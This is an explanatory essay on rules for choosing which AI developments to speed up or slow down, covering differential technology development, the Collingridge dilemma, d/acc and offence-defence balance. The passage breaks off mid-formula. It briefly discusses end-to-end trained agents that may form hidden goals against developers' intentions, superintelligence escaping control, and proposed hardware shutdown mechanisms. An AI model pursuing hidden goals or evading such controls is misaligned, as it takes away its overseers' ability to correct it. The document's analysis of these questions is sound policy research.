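# Heuristics for deciding which AI developments to pursue and which to avoid

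## What a rule for steering technology has to do

Developers can use artificial intelligence (AI) to design drugs, guide weapons, tutor children or write the code for the next generation of AI. Funders, companies, researchers and governments have to choose which uses to pursue before anyone knows the consequences. Philosophers, economists and engineers have proposed general rules for making that choice. One rule is to prioritise defensive technologies over offensive ones. Another is to avoid anything that nobody can undo, and a third is to go no faster than developers can learn about harms.

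Rules for steering technology are heuristics that use a few observable features of a technology instead of a full calculation of its consequences. They rank *directions*, meaning kinds of AI system, application or research programme that someone can advance or hold back separately from AI as a whole.

### Transformative technology

The choice of which technologies to pursue matters most when a technology could be transformative, meaning that it could change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky applied this standard to AI in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. He defined transformative AI by its effects, so a system could qualify without matching human abilities. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, by his colleague Luke Muehlhauser,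 says most readers underestimated how large a change this definition requires. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than after the Black Death or the two world wars.

The size of a change is only part of what makes it transformative. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) conclude that past technological transformations have all involved practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could reverse with the will, knowledge and resources it has. Removing electricity today would kill many people because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons have few economic uses, but they permanently changed how great powers think about war. "AI is transformative" can therefore mean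 that AI will irreversibly change one important domain, that it will spread through the whole economy as electricity did, or that it will remake civilisation. People who argue about AI policy often have different meanings in mind.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons to expect AI to have a large effect. AI has uses in nearly every sector, it substitutes for thinking where earlier machines mostly replaced physical labour, it can act without a human in the loop, and it may come to improve itself. Self-improvement has no precedent, which limits how much we can learn from earlier technologies such as the steam engine.

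### Whether, how fast, and in which direction

Arguments about AI often fail to separate three choices: whether to build a given kind of system at all, how fast to go, and which kinds of system should get the effort. Deciding one need not decide the others. A laboratory that delays a model by six months changes only the speed. If it moves half its staff from autonomous agents to forecasting tools, it changes the direction, perhaps without affecting the overall pace. A ban on one class of system determines whether that class gets built, but not what engineers should work on instead.

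Pace matters even if the order of inventions stays fixed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last hundred years of discoveries squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been riskier. The faster pace causes trouble only because technology speeds up while human thought, committees and legislatures do not. The thought experiment shows how speed could cause harm, but not how much, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that fast progress would be worse overall.

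A rule that suits a government may be useless to a doctoral student, because the people who steer technology have different means of doing so. Funders decide which proposals to pay for, and sometimes they get an advisory role along with the grant, which can make a laboratory more careful without making it faster. Laboratories decide what to train, what to release and to whom. Individual researchers choose their topics and can refuse work or resign. Large buyers, such as armies and hospital systems, create demand for one design over another. States have the widest range of means: subsidies, taxes, procurement, liability law, licences and bans. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, also draw attention to outsiders such as insurers and campaign groups, who can give a technology legitimacy or withhold it.

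### When a simple rule beats a calculation

The textbook alternative to a rule is to list every possible outcome of each direction, assign each outcome a probability and a value, and pick the direction with the best expected result. This works for roulette, where the probabilities are known. The economist Frank Knight called such situations *risk*, and used *uncertainty* for situations where the probabilities are not available. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same as in Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Volz and Gigerenzer, 2012) argues that the best method for decisions under risk is generally not the best for decisions under uncertainty.

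Their main example comes from finance. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a model that calculates the optimal way to divide money among investments, using estimates of their returns and of how much they move together. A much cruder rule, called 1/N, splits the money equally among all N investments. When DeMiguel and colleagues compared the two on data that hadn't been used to fit the model, 1/N did better, and none of twelve other optimising models consistently beat it. They estimated that with 50 investments, the optimising model would need some 500 years of stock prices to outperform 1/N.

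Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain results like this with a standard formula from statistics:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between a method's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change with the particular sample used to fit it. Noise is the error that no method can remove. A flexible method has low bias, but with little data it also fits chance features of the sample, which raises its variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. More complex curves matched the sample better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on other days. Using a heuristic means accepting some bias in exchange for much less variance.

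Tallying means counting the reasons on each side and giving every reason the same weight. Across 20 data sets, it predicted better on average than multiple regression, the usual method for estimating how much each reason should count. Earlier work had found that tallying does well when the outcome is hard to predict (the available reasons, or cues, explain no more than half of its variation), when there are ten or fewer past cases per cue, and when the cues overlap. Decisions about transformative technology meet these conditions by a wide margin. The list that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce has five technological transformations since 1770, and any serious model of AI's effects would have many more than five unknowns. Circumstances also keep changing, so weights estimated from the age of railways may not hold.

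Rules of thumb work better than calculation only in some environments. Where the probabilities are known, as in a lottery, calculation works better. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer note in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (2022) that, with enough data, regression also outperforms take-the-best, a rule that decides by the single most reliable cue that separates two options. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which take-the-best had no bias and should have been ideal, but a more elaborate version of the rule still performed better.

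Steering AI differs from choosing investments or judging city sizes in two more ways. The experiments score a rule by its average accuracy over many similar cases, but with a transformative technology one mistake could outweigh every success. Tallying also requires knowing whether each reason counts for or against a choice, and with AI people often disagree about that. For example, they dispute whether publishing a model's parameters makes the world safer. The research on heuristics therefore gives good grounds for distrusting elaborate forecasts of AI's consequences, but much weaker grounds for trusting any particular rule.

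### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in 1980 why it is hard to time the control of a technology. Early on, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, in his words, "control has become costly and slow", because industries, habits and other technologies have developed around it.

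Part of the difficulty is that forecasts can be self-fulfilling. In Collingridge's example, electricity planners assume generous growth in demand, to be safe, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, and the forecast looks correct. Investment in computing capacity for AI could follow the same pattern.

His remedies, which Genus and Stirling think his admirers have neglected, do not require better forecasts. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer those with a low *control cost*, the cost of correcting a mistaken decision. He also listed warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment, and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An engineer can check for all four before the technology has any social effects, so a heuristic can use them. The largest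 AI data centres have at least the last three.

Following this advice means giving up economies of scale, because it favors small and flexible systems. Later critics argued that Collingridge exaggerated the contrast between "too early" and "too late", because much learning and correction happens in between, while engineers are still developing the product. He also never worked out who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get a say against the firms and ministries promoting it.

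### If every capability arrives in the end

A common objection is that steering is futile because somebody will build whatever can be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) stated this idea carefully in *The Future of Humanity* as the technological completion conjecture. According to the conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as research and development do not effectively stop. On this view, neglecting a line of research only delays the capability, since general progress eventually opens an indirect way to reach it or makes the direct way require very little effort.

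Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. Some physically possible technology might stay too difficult forever, the world might never develop one that it could have, or research might stop. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when each capability will arrive. Funding can bring one capability forward and leave another for later, and Bostrom says the results may depend on the order of arrival, the laws and customs in place at the time, and what people then choose to do. Two histories can end with the same capabilities but differ enormously in how many people survived.

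The conjecture gives no dates, so fifty years of restraint would not refute it. It also gives no reason to think a fifty-year delay worthless. The conjecture differs from the claim that if one laboratory declines to build a system, a competitor will build the same one next year. That claim concerns the short run and needs its own evidence.

### Two positions that reject steering

Accelerationists think steering technology does more harm than good. O'Neill and colleagues, who oppose them, summarise the Silicon Valley version, "effective accelerationism", as a call for fast, unconstrained development, above all of AI, on the grounds that everything good comes from growth and that free markets organise a technological society best. A stronger case against steering starts from Collingridge's own observations that experts who work for large organisations tend to be too optimistic about the technologies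 those organisations favour, and that governments that pick winners lock in their errors. If the people doing the steering know so little, they may entrench an incumbent or delay a cure, and the people harmed by the delay never find out.

That argument is strong against confident central planning but weaker against any steering at all. Markets correct mistakes after losses appear, which works only while someone can still recover from them, and practically irreversible change rules out recovery. Declining to steer also doesn't leave the direction open, because military budgets, existing subsidies and the prospect of profit already favour some kinds of AI over others. "Do not steer" is itself a heuristic, and it depends on mistakes being corrected before they become locked in.

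The view at the other extreme is that nobody should build superintelligence, a system that surpasses people in almost every kind of thinking. Some authors cited by O'Neill and colleagues argue that machines able to improve themselves and pursue their own goals would probably cause human extinction. If they are right, developing other technologies first would not make such a machine acceptable while the danger remains, and rules for choosing directions apply only to systems short of superintelligence. The completion conjecture does not refute this view, since a long delay could still be worthwhile. The dispute is about whether any builder could keep control of a superintelligence, and whether a prohibition could bind everyone able to build one. Expert opinion does not settle it. In a survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, about two thirds of computer scientists thought good outcomes from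 advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, while 38% put the chance of a catastrophe such as extinction at 10% or more.

### Four questions for any rule

Between these extremes, a rule for choosing directions has to pass four tests.

1. Does it tell directions apart? "Build AI that benefits humanity" approves nearly every proposal, since nearly every sponsor expects benefits. A general-purpose technology makes the test harder, because one method can serve both protective and harmful ends.
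2. Can anyone know its inputs in time? A rule that needs a technology's final effects on society runs straight into the Collingridge dilemma. A rule that needs only its cost, unit size or degree of autonomy may not.
3. Can anyone act on it? Some identifiable funder, laboratory, researcher, buyer or state must have the means to follow the rule, and following it must change what gets built, or when.
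4. How bad are its mistakes? Every rule will sometimes block a good technology and sometimes let a harmful one through. A rule that wrongly holds up a medicine for two years and a rule that wrongly permits a weapon nobody can contain may have exactly the same error rate.

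## Speed up what lowers risk and slow what raises it

Even if somebody will eventually build every important technology, people can influence what else exists when a dangerous one arrives. Bostrom proposed a policy for this, *differential technological development*, in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The policy is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, for example, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and as long a delay as possible for biological weapons.

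Bostrom focused on when technologies are developed because he doubted that anyone could completely enforce a ban on one with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since minor violations do only minor damage, but a single violation could be fatal if the technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild. Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he compares them to the locks on his house, which wouldn't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He finds it plausible that opponents of nuclear power stopped or delayed some types of nuclear technology without a legal ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

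Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for governments and research funders, and *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024) is the peer-reviewed version. Most work on responsible innovation tries to shape one technology at a time. Sandbrink and his co-authors instead look for technologies that reduce the risks of others, and try to change their relative timing. In a summary of the preprint, they define four categories, to which it is easy to add AI examples:

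- *Risk-increasing technologies* harm society, either gradually or through their potential to cause a catastrophe. An AI system that breaks into computer networks without human help would be one.
- *Safety technologies* reduce the harm by modifying the risky technology. Training that makes a language model refuse to help design a pathogen belongs here.
- *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm but leave the risky technology as it is. AI that repairs flaws in a hospital's software protects the hospital whichever system attacks it.
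- *Substitute technologies* provide similar benefits with less risk. A forecasting tool that only answers questions might replace an agent that acts on its own forecasts.

The line between safety and defensive technologies is blurry. In his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive, although carmakers build them into the car. For planning, who has to cooperate matters more than how a technology is classified. A safety technology only works if the developers of the risky system adopt it, but a hospital can defend itself by repairing its software without the attacker's cooperation.

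Lowering risk can also do more harm than good. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis describes a technology with a tiny risk and large benefits for people alive today. Slowing it would count as differential development but could still be a mistake. Sandbrink and colleagues present their approach as one way to generate options, which then need a broader assessment.

The argument for following the rule has four premises:

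1. The order in which technologies arrive changes the total risk.
2. Someone can tell early enough whether a technology will raise or lower risk.
3. Someone can move the arrival of one technology relative to another.
4. Other people's reactions do not cancel the gain.

If any of these is false in a particular case, the rule gives no reason to act in that case.

### The order of arrival

Technologies that arrive early attract investment, set standards and shape the laws that later ones have to fit. The order can also matter for safety. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to develop long sea voyages before vaccines, and he thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the huge epidemics in the New World. Doctors in China were inoculating people against smallpox by 1549, so something similar to vaccines was within reach. But nobody can test this imagined history,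 and the vaccines would have helped only if the sailors had shared them.

Individual projects provide better evidence, since protections added late often fail. In the 1960s, the American government required nuclear weapons to have permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming without a code. The armed forces resented the locks, took many years to adopt them fully, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

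*Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Paul Christiano's argument that speeding up all progress matters little in the very long run, because material progress will eventually level off anyway. He was replying to people who want to speed up everything because past growth made societies richer and better at coping with trouble. If someone had magically replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, he argues, people would have enjoyed the next hundred years more, but afterwards all the same things would have happened a century sooner. Developing technologies in a safer order, however, could determine whether humanity survives to reach that plateau. Christiano's argument is persuasive only if the distant future matters a great deal, since a patient who dies waiting for a drug gains nothing from a safer order.

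### Telling early what a technology will do

Bostrom's own recommendations show how hard it is to classify a technology in advance. In 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. He thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that superintelligence would shorten the dangerous period between inventing self-replicating nanomachines and deploying defences against them. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence risk-reducing. In 2002, more people worried about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wonders whether people's classifications simply follow their current worries.

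Nielsen has found that well-informed people often disagree about the same technology, with some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. Brain-computer interfaces might help humans keep up with advanced AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to influence people's thoughts. Some see geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, as a remedy for global warming, but Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let one person drastically change the climate.

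Brian Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers whether broader categories such as education, cognitive enhancement and economic growth lower risk overall. He can't tell, since each speeds up both technology and wisdom. Growth encourages trade and democracy, for example, but also brings dangerous inventions forward. Tomasik thinks the important question is whether a given amount of growth brings more wisdom when it is fast or slow. He thinks the debate often addresses the wrong question, whether a richer world is more reflective, which it probably is. He leans towards slow growth, because medieval people who somehow reached the verge of building AI would have lacked centuries of learning about institutions and ethics. He also recognises that AI progress may be only loosely tied to the economy, and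 that a slump could lead to a war that speeds AI up.

He is more confident that faster computer hardware raises risk, for reasons Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Cheap hardware may bring general AI sooner, favour brute-force systems that are hard to understand, and let more groups join a race. It can also build up unused computing power, so that a single software insight produces a sudden jump in ability. Tomasik questions the brute-force point, because a system that copied a human brain might be easier to control than one designed from scratch.

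One style of argument can also reverse any verdict. Someone might advocate speeding up a dangerous technology while it is weak, so that people take its risks seriously before it becomes strong. Bostrom calls this "second-guessing", and Tomasik shares his scepticism. The same concern for safety could also justify slowing the technology to give people more time to think.

Early judgement is sometimes possible, though. Sandberg begins with a failure: Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers used it to develop the stealth bomber. He then describes three situations in which foresight is easier:

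- The risk follows from a defining feature. Physicists knew that nuclear bombs would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions.
- The technology improves in small steps, so its earlier versions give a preview. Anyone who had seen earlier language software could foresee that better versions would help fraudsters.
- The technology spreads slowly enough for people to observe its effects, as cars did.

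Sandberg thinks the approach is least likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and mixed. AI as a whole is a general-purpose technology, so the approach is more likely to work for specific applications of AI. It is much easier to judge whether a program that screens orders for dangerous DNA will lower risk than whether a better training method will.

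### Moving one technology relative to another

In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in the Forum introduction, Bostrom points out that scientists who call funding cuts for risky research futile almost never say the same about funding increases. If researchers elsewhere would do the same work anyway, extra money would be wasted too. Self-interest could explain the double standard. A country might expect a technology to harm the whole world whether or not it funds the work, and so fund it to get the small benefit that goes to the inventor.

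Sandberg reviewed past attempts to stop technologies and found that none of the bans was completely effective. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many parties have a say. AI fits both descriptions at different stages. Training the largest models requires data centres that are hard to hide, but copying an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) requires very little infrastructure. Commercial demand is strong at both stages.

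Deliberate efforts to speed up a technology have sometimes succeeded. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their goal forward by at least a decade, but he considers them poor precedents because they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more peaceful example. He also lists three conditions under which a technical fix for a social problem tends to work: the fix acts directly on the cause, people agree on how to measure success, and engineers have an existing core technology to improve. DNA screening comes close to meeting all three. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, acts directly on its problem but has no agreed measure of success.

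Nielsen's account of markets suggests that extra effort is needed where markets don't fix harms on their own. He describes a *safety loop*, in which customers who suffer immediate and obvious harm push companies to fix it. For example, after three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed in their first year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer planes. The loop is weak when the harm is delayed, hard to measure, spread across many people or borne by someone other than the customer. Refrigerator makers switched from ammonia to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer, and markets alone did not fix that damage.

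For AI, this suggests that companies will work to reduce false answers without outside help, since paying users notice them. They have less reason to prevent a model from helping someone attack a stranger. Philanthropists and governments will usually achieve more by funding protections for third parties. Nielsen adds that wherever the market fails to provide safety, a society has to build other institutions, such as taxes on risk or new forms of collective funding.

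### Reactions that cancel the gain

A protective technology that works can still fail to lower risk if people respond by taking more chances. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Economists call this risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* contains a mathematical model of an AI laboratory and a group of outside safety researchers. In one version, the laboratory first decides how much safety work to do and how capable a system to build. The outsiders then add their own safety work, which always raises the chance of survival because the laboratory can no longer respond.

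AI laboratories make decisions continually, so they can adjust their plans in response to outside safety work. A laboratory that expects outsiders to make its next system safer might choose to build a more capable one. Safety work is therefore more likely to reduce risk when it arrives after the laboratory has made its main decisions, or when the laboratory would not have built anything more powerful anyway.

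If one country slows down alone, another may take the lead. Tomasik considers this possibility for the United States and China and guesses that it matters less than the direct benefit of slower technology, partly because slower American military research would reduce the pressure on other countries. A government that fears falling behind might reasonably judge differently.

### A model of the gap

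A simple model shows how these reactions affect the result. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives *g* years before the technology that protects against it. During this gap, a catastrophe can happen at a constant rate of *h* per year. The chance of getting through the gap without a catastrophe is exp(−*hg*), so:

Risk = 1 − exp(−*hg*)

The table uses a rate of 5% a year and a gap of four years as its starting point.

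| What changes | Length of gap | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 18.1% |
| The danger arrives a year later | 3 years | 13.9% |
| The danger arrives a year later and the protection 0.8 years later | 3.8 years | 17.3% |
| The protection arrives a year earlier and the danger half a year earlier | 3.5 years | 16.1% |

*Coupling* is the degree to which speeding up or slowing down one technology does the same to another. Delaying the dangerous technology by a year lowers the risk by more than four percentage points if the protection against it stays on schedule, but by less than one point if most of the delay carries over to the protection. Delays could easily carry over in AI, where researchers often need a dangerous system to develop and test protection against it.

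An intervention backfires when it lengthens the time between the danger arriving and the protection arriving. Delaying the danger by a year backfires if it delays the protection by more than a year, perhaps because safety researchers lose their funding along with their access to the system. Bringing the protection forward by a year backfires if it brings the danger forward by more than a year. Nielsen and others have argued that some alignment and safety work plausibly sped up progress toward superintelligence. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell, and the sales can pay for a more powerful successor.

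The formula ignores all other dangers. Sandberg describes an argument for approaching AI cautiously but quickly, because safe superintelligence might help with other threats and humanity remains exposed to them until it arrives. Suppose these threats add a hazard of *b* per year until the protection exists. In the third row of the table, the delay shortens the gap by 0.2 years, which removes 0.2 × 5% = 1 percentage point of accumulated hazard, but it also prolongs exposure to the other threats by 0.8 years. The delay does more harm than good if *b* is above 1.25% a year, since 0.8 × 1.25% = 1%. Two people who agree about everything else could still disagree about delaying AI because one puts *b* at 0.5% and the other at 2%. Bringing the protection forward avoids this trade-off, because it also shortens exposure to the other threats.

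The model also assumes that *h* stays constant and that the protection works perfectly as soon as it arrives. But *h* would probably rise as more people got the technology, so limiting its spread could reduce risk even if neither arrival date moved.

### Differential AI development

Forethought, a research organisation, applies the idea within AI and calls it *differential AI development*. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) distinguishes between applications of AI and AI's underlying methods, or paradigms. People can try to speed up or slow down either. For example, building automated negotiation tools would speed up an application, restricting AI that designs pathogens would slow one down, and taxing a risky way of training agents would slow down a method.

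Forethought gives the scaffolded agent as an example of a safer method. Ordinary software repeatedly prompts a language model and passes its written output from step to step, so people can inspect much of what passes between the steps. The alternative is to train an agent end to end by rewarding it for results, which Forethought worries is more likely to produce hidden goals that conflict with the developers' intentions.

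Changing methods could have lasting effects because later systems build on earlier foundations. But it is expensive, since wealthy companies often develop the dominant methods. One method may also become dominant no matter what funders do, and better methods may speed up AI as a whole more than better applications would. Forethought suggests that outsiders could realistically ensure a promising method gets enough early investment for a serious trial. The distinction between methods and applications isn't always sharp, since an application of one generation of AI can become the foundation of the next.

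### Speeding up compared with slowing down

Forethought concentrates on speeding up risk-reducing applications, partly because this is more cooperative. Many people are sincerely trying to advance powerful technologies, and delay has real downsides, so trying to slow them down creates opponents. Forethought thinks almost everyone will support faster progress on beneficial applications. It also considers speeding up easier. One funder can speed up a protective technology by paying for it, whereas stopping an invention requires everyone capable of making it to hold back, and if one investor withdraws, another may take over. This approach resembles part of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc, which favours defensive technologies.

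This case is strongest when people agree about what lowers risk, and Nielsen's examples show that they often don't. A funder acting alone can build a useful defence that everyone else overlooked, but it can also mistake something harmful for a defence and build that. Sandberg notes that acceleration will also meet opposition when one field's gain is another's loss, as when a government moves money within a fixed research budget. Nielsen adds a political objection that even neutral-looking development gives more power to people who understand and control technology, because it assumes that the cure for technology is more technology.

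Another objection is that market forces will outweigh the effort. Companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities, and a philanthropist who funds an application may displace a company that would have built it. AI may also soon make the same work so cheap that an early start hardly matters. Forethought accepts that large and lasting boosts will be hard to achieve, but replies that a brief acceleration can still be valuable if it comes at a crucial time or if early progress compounds. It recommends applications that companies neglect and work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments limited by the speed of biology.

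The work could also become obsolete. Deep learning made earlier automated translation tools redundant, and similar changes could overtake today's safety applications. Forethought therefore prefers projects that produce benefits soon, or resources such as high-quality data sets that will remain useful when the models change. Software written around the quirks of one model is a worse use of effort.

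For people worried about advanced AI, the most serious objection is that speeding up any application may speed up AI in general. Forethought's answer depends on the application. Negotiation tools, for example, are peripheral to core AI research. They might attract investment by adding to the excitement about AI, but they might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. Forethought expects the net effect on timing to be very small. It has not measured this effect, but its judgement is plausible for an application that contributes nothing to the design of new models.

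Automating research is different because it raises the coupling problem again. A tool that speeds up one field may help automate others, including AI research. Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI arrived later. The answer may change over time, because going without protective AI applications does more harm as AI comes to handle more of what matters.

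### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Speeding up safety relative to capability requires measuring the two separately. Developers measure both with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested how closely dozens of chat models' scores on safety benchmarks then in common use tracked the models' general capabilities and the amount of computation used to train them. Many of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

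When a benchmark behaves like this, a laboratory can raise its safety score just by training a more capable model and present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Funders who rewarded such scores would be paying for general AI progress, which could speed up the danger as much as the protection.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something important. More capable models may be safer in some respects, for instance because they make fewer factual mistakes. But that kind of safety comes with ordinary progress, so a funder with limited money would do better to support something else. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A badly designed test could be unrelated to capability because its results are mostly noise.

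These results come from 2024 models and benchmarks, and the correlations may differ for later systems. Funders can still ask applicants to show that a method makes a model safer without changing its general capability.

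## Favour defence over attack

It is hard to judge early whether a technology will raise or lower total risk. It may be easier to judge whether it helps people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them. The idea of favouring defence may be more than two thousand years old. Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states. They also spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

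### Measuring the offence-defence balance

The *offence-defence balance* is how much it costs to attack successfully compared with what it costs to prevent the attack. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome a neighbour's $1 million of defences, the usual definition puts the balance at 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out a hidden assumption here, that $6 million would be just enough to overcome $2 million. Their own measure drops it:

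R(D) = D / A(D)

D is what the defender has invested, and A(D) is the least an attacker must invest to expect a chosen degree of success. A higher R means an easier attack. In the example, R is one third, but it may rise or fall as the defender invests more.

The balance between attack and defence only makes sense for a particular goal, kind of conflict and set of opponents. For example, AI could make it easier to steal a clinic's records but harder to black out a national grid. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings of the term, such as the damage done or the ease of coercion, and concludes that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push the balance towards defence in either case. That is good advice for a funder comparing two projects, who only needs to know which way each would shift the balance, but a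 laboratory about to release a model that helps both sides has to know which side it would help more.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made defence the centre of a wider programme in a 2023 essay on techno-optimism. Buterin (2025) restated the programme a year later in *d/acc*, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

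A *defensive* technology makes protection easier relative to attack. Air filters, for example, remove viruses that nobody has identified yet. A *decentralised* technology works without giving a central authority more power, such as a vaccine that anyone with an ordinary medical laboratory can make from open instructions. A *democratic* technology lets people judge for themselves and take part in decisions, instead of leaving an elite to decide what is true or good for everyone.

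These aims can conflict. If a laboratory lets only vetted companies use a model that finds software flaws, it helps defence but also decides who counts as a defender. If it publishes the model's weights, it spreads power but also helps attackers. A parliament could vote by a large majority to monitor every computer in the country, which would be democratic but highly centralised. A market in private security is decentralised, but people who can't afford protection have no say in it.

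The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that strong AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, too soon for defensive technologies to be ready. In response, he proposed emergency measures, starting with making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. He would even consider holding owners liable when an AI hacks into their equipment, to give everyone a reason to secure their systems.

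If liability were too weak, Buterin would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation every week. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties, and they could not authorise one machine without authorising all of them. This treats everyone equally, but it also gives three organisations the power to shut down most of the world's AI. Buterin calls both liability and the hardware limit temporary, since he thinks whatever runs on a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

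He has kept looking for protections that don't have this drawback. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discuss "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away individual freedom.

### Why cheap defence might reduce the need for central control

Buterin's political argument runs as follows:

1. Where attack is cheap, people who cannot protect themselves face a constant threat.
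2. They end up either fighting each other or accepting a protector strong enough to stop everyone else.
3. Nobody can easily remove a protector that strong.
4. Cheaper defence takes away the reason for accepting one.

He cites Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose peoples long lived largely outside state control. He has also contrasted island powers, which he thinks tended towards freedom and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. These examples are suggestive, but he chose them to fit. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns was also an island power, but it restricted foreign trade for two centuries.

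Medieval castles show that cheap defence isn't enough. Their walls protected lords but did little for the peasants outside, whom the lords could then dominate. Buterin explicitly excludes this kind of defence, so his argument depends on who can afford protection as well as what it costs.

He also doubts that a central protector would keep people safe. He thinks militaries are the most likely to build a disastrous superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety laws. He adds that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid pandemic, though scientists still dispute its origin.

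### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom came close to the opposite conclusion in 2019. According to his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. Sandberg gives the example of nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and expensive plants, though physicists had no reason to assume this in advance. If people could have set off a chain reaction with household ingredients, widespread knowledge of the method could plausibly have ended civilisation.

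Decentralisation makes this problem worse. Suppose, for illustration, that each group able to build such a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* groups, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is 0.1% a year for a thousand groups and 63% for a million, even though each group is equally unlikely to use the weapon in both cases.

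Bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to hide, so Bostrom considered surveillance. In one of his scenarios, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. Buterin cites this as an example of the centralised safety he wants to avoid.

They disagree mainly about whether a cheap defence exists against the worst inventions. One might exist for airborne viruses. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear masks or stay at home when a cheap tester detects the virus. The numbers are fictional, but the mechanism is sound because an outbreak shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average.

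Other biological threats may be harder to stop. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker one. There would be no cheap defence against a nuclear bomb made in a kitchen. Spreading power is a reasonable policy for threats like the virus but a terrible one for those like the kitchen bomb, and nobody knows how many future inventions will resemble each.

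### More investment can change which side benefits

Even for a single kind of attack, the answer can change over time. Garfinkel and Dafoe model attackers and defenders who both search the same software for flaws. Attackers benefit only from flaws that the defenders have missed, which security specialists call *zero days*. If the software contains N flaws, the attackers find A of them at random and the defenders find D, then the expected number of zero days is:

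A × (N − D) / N

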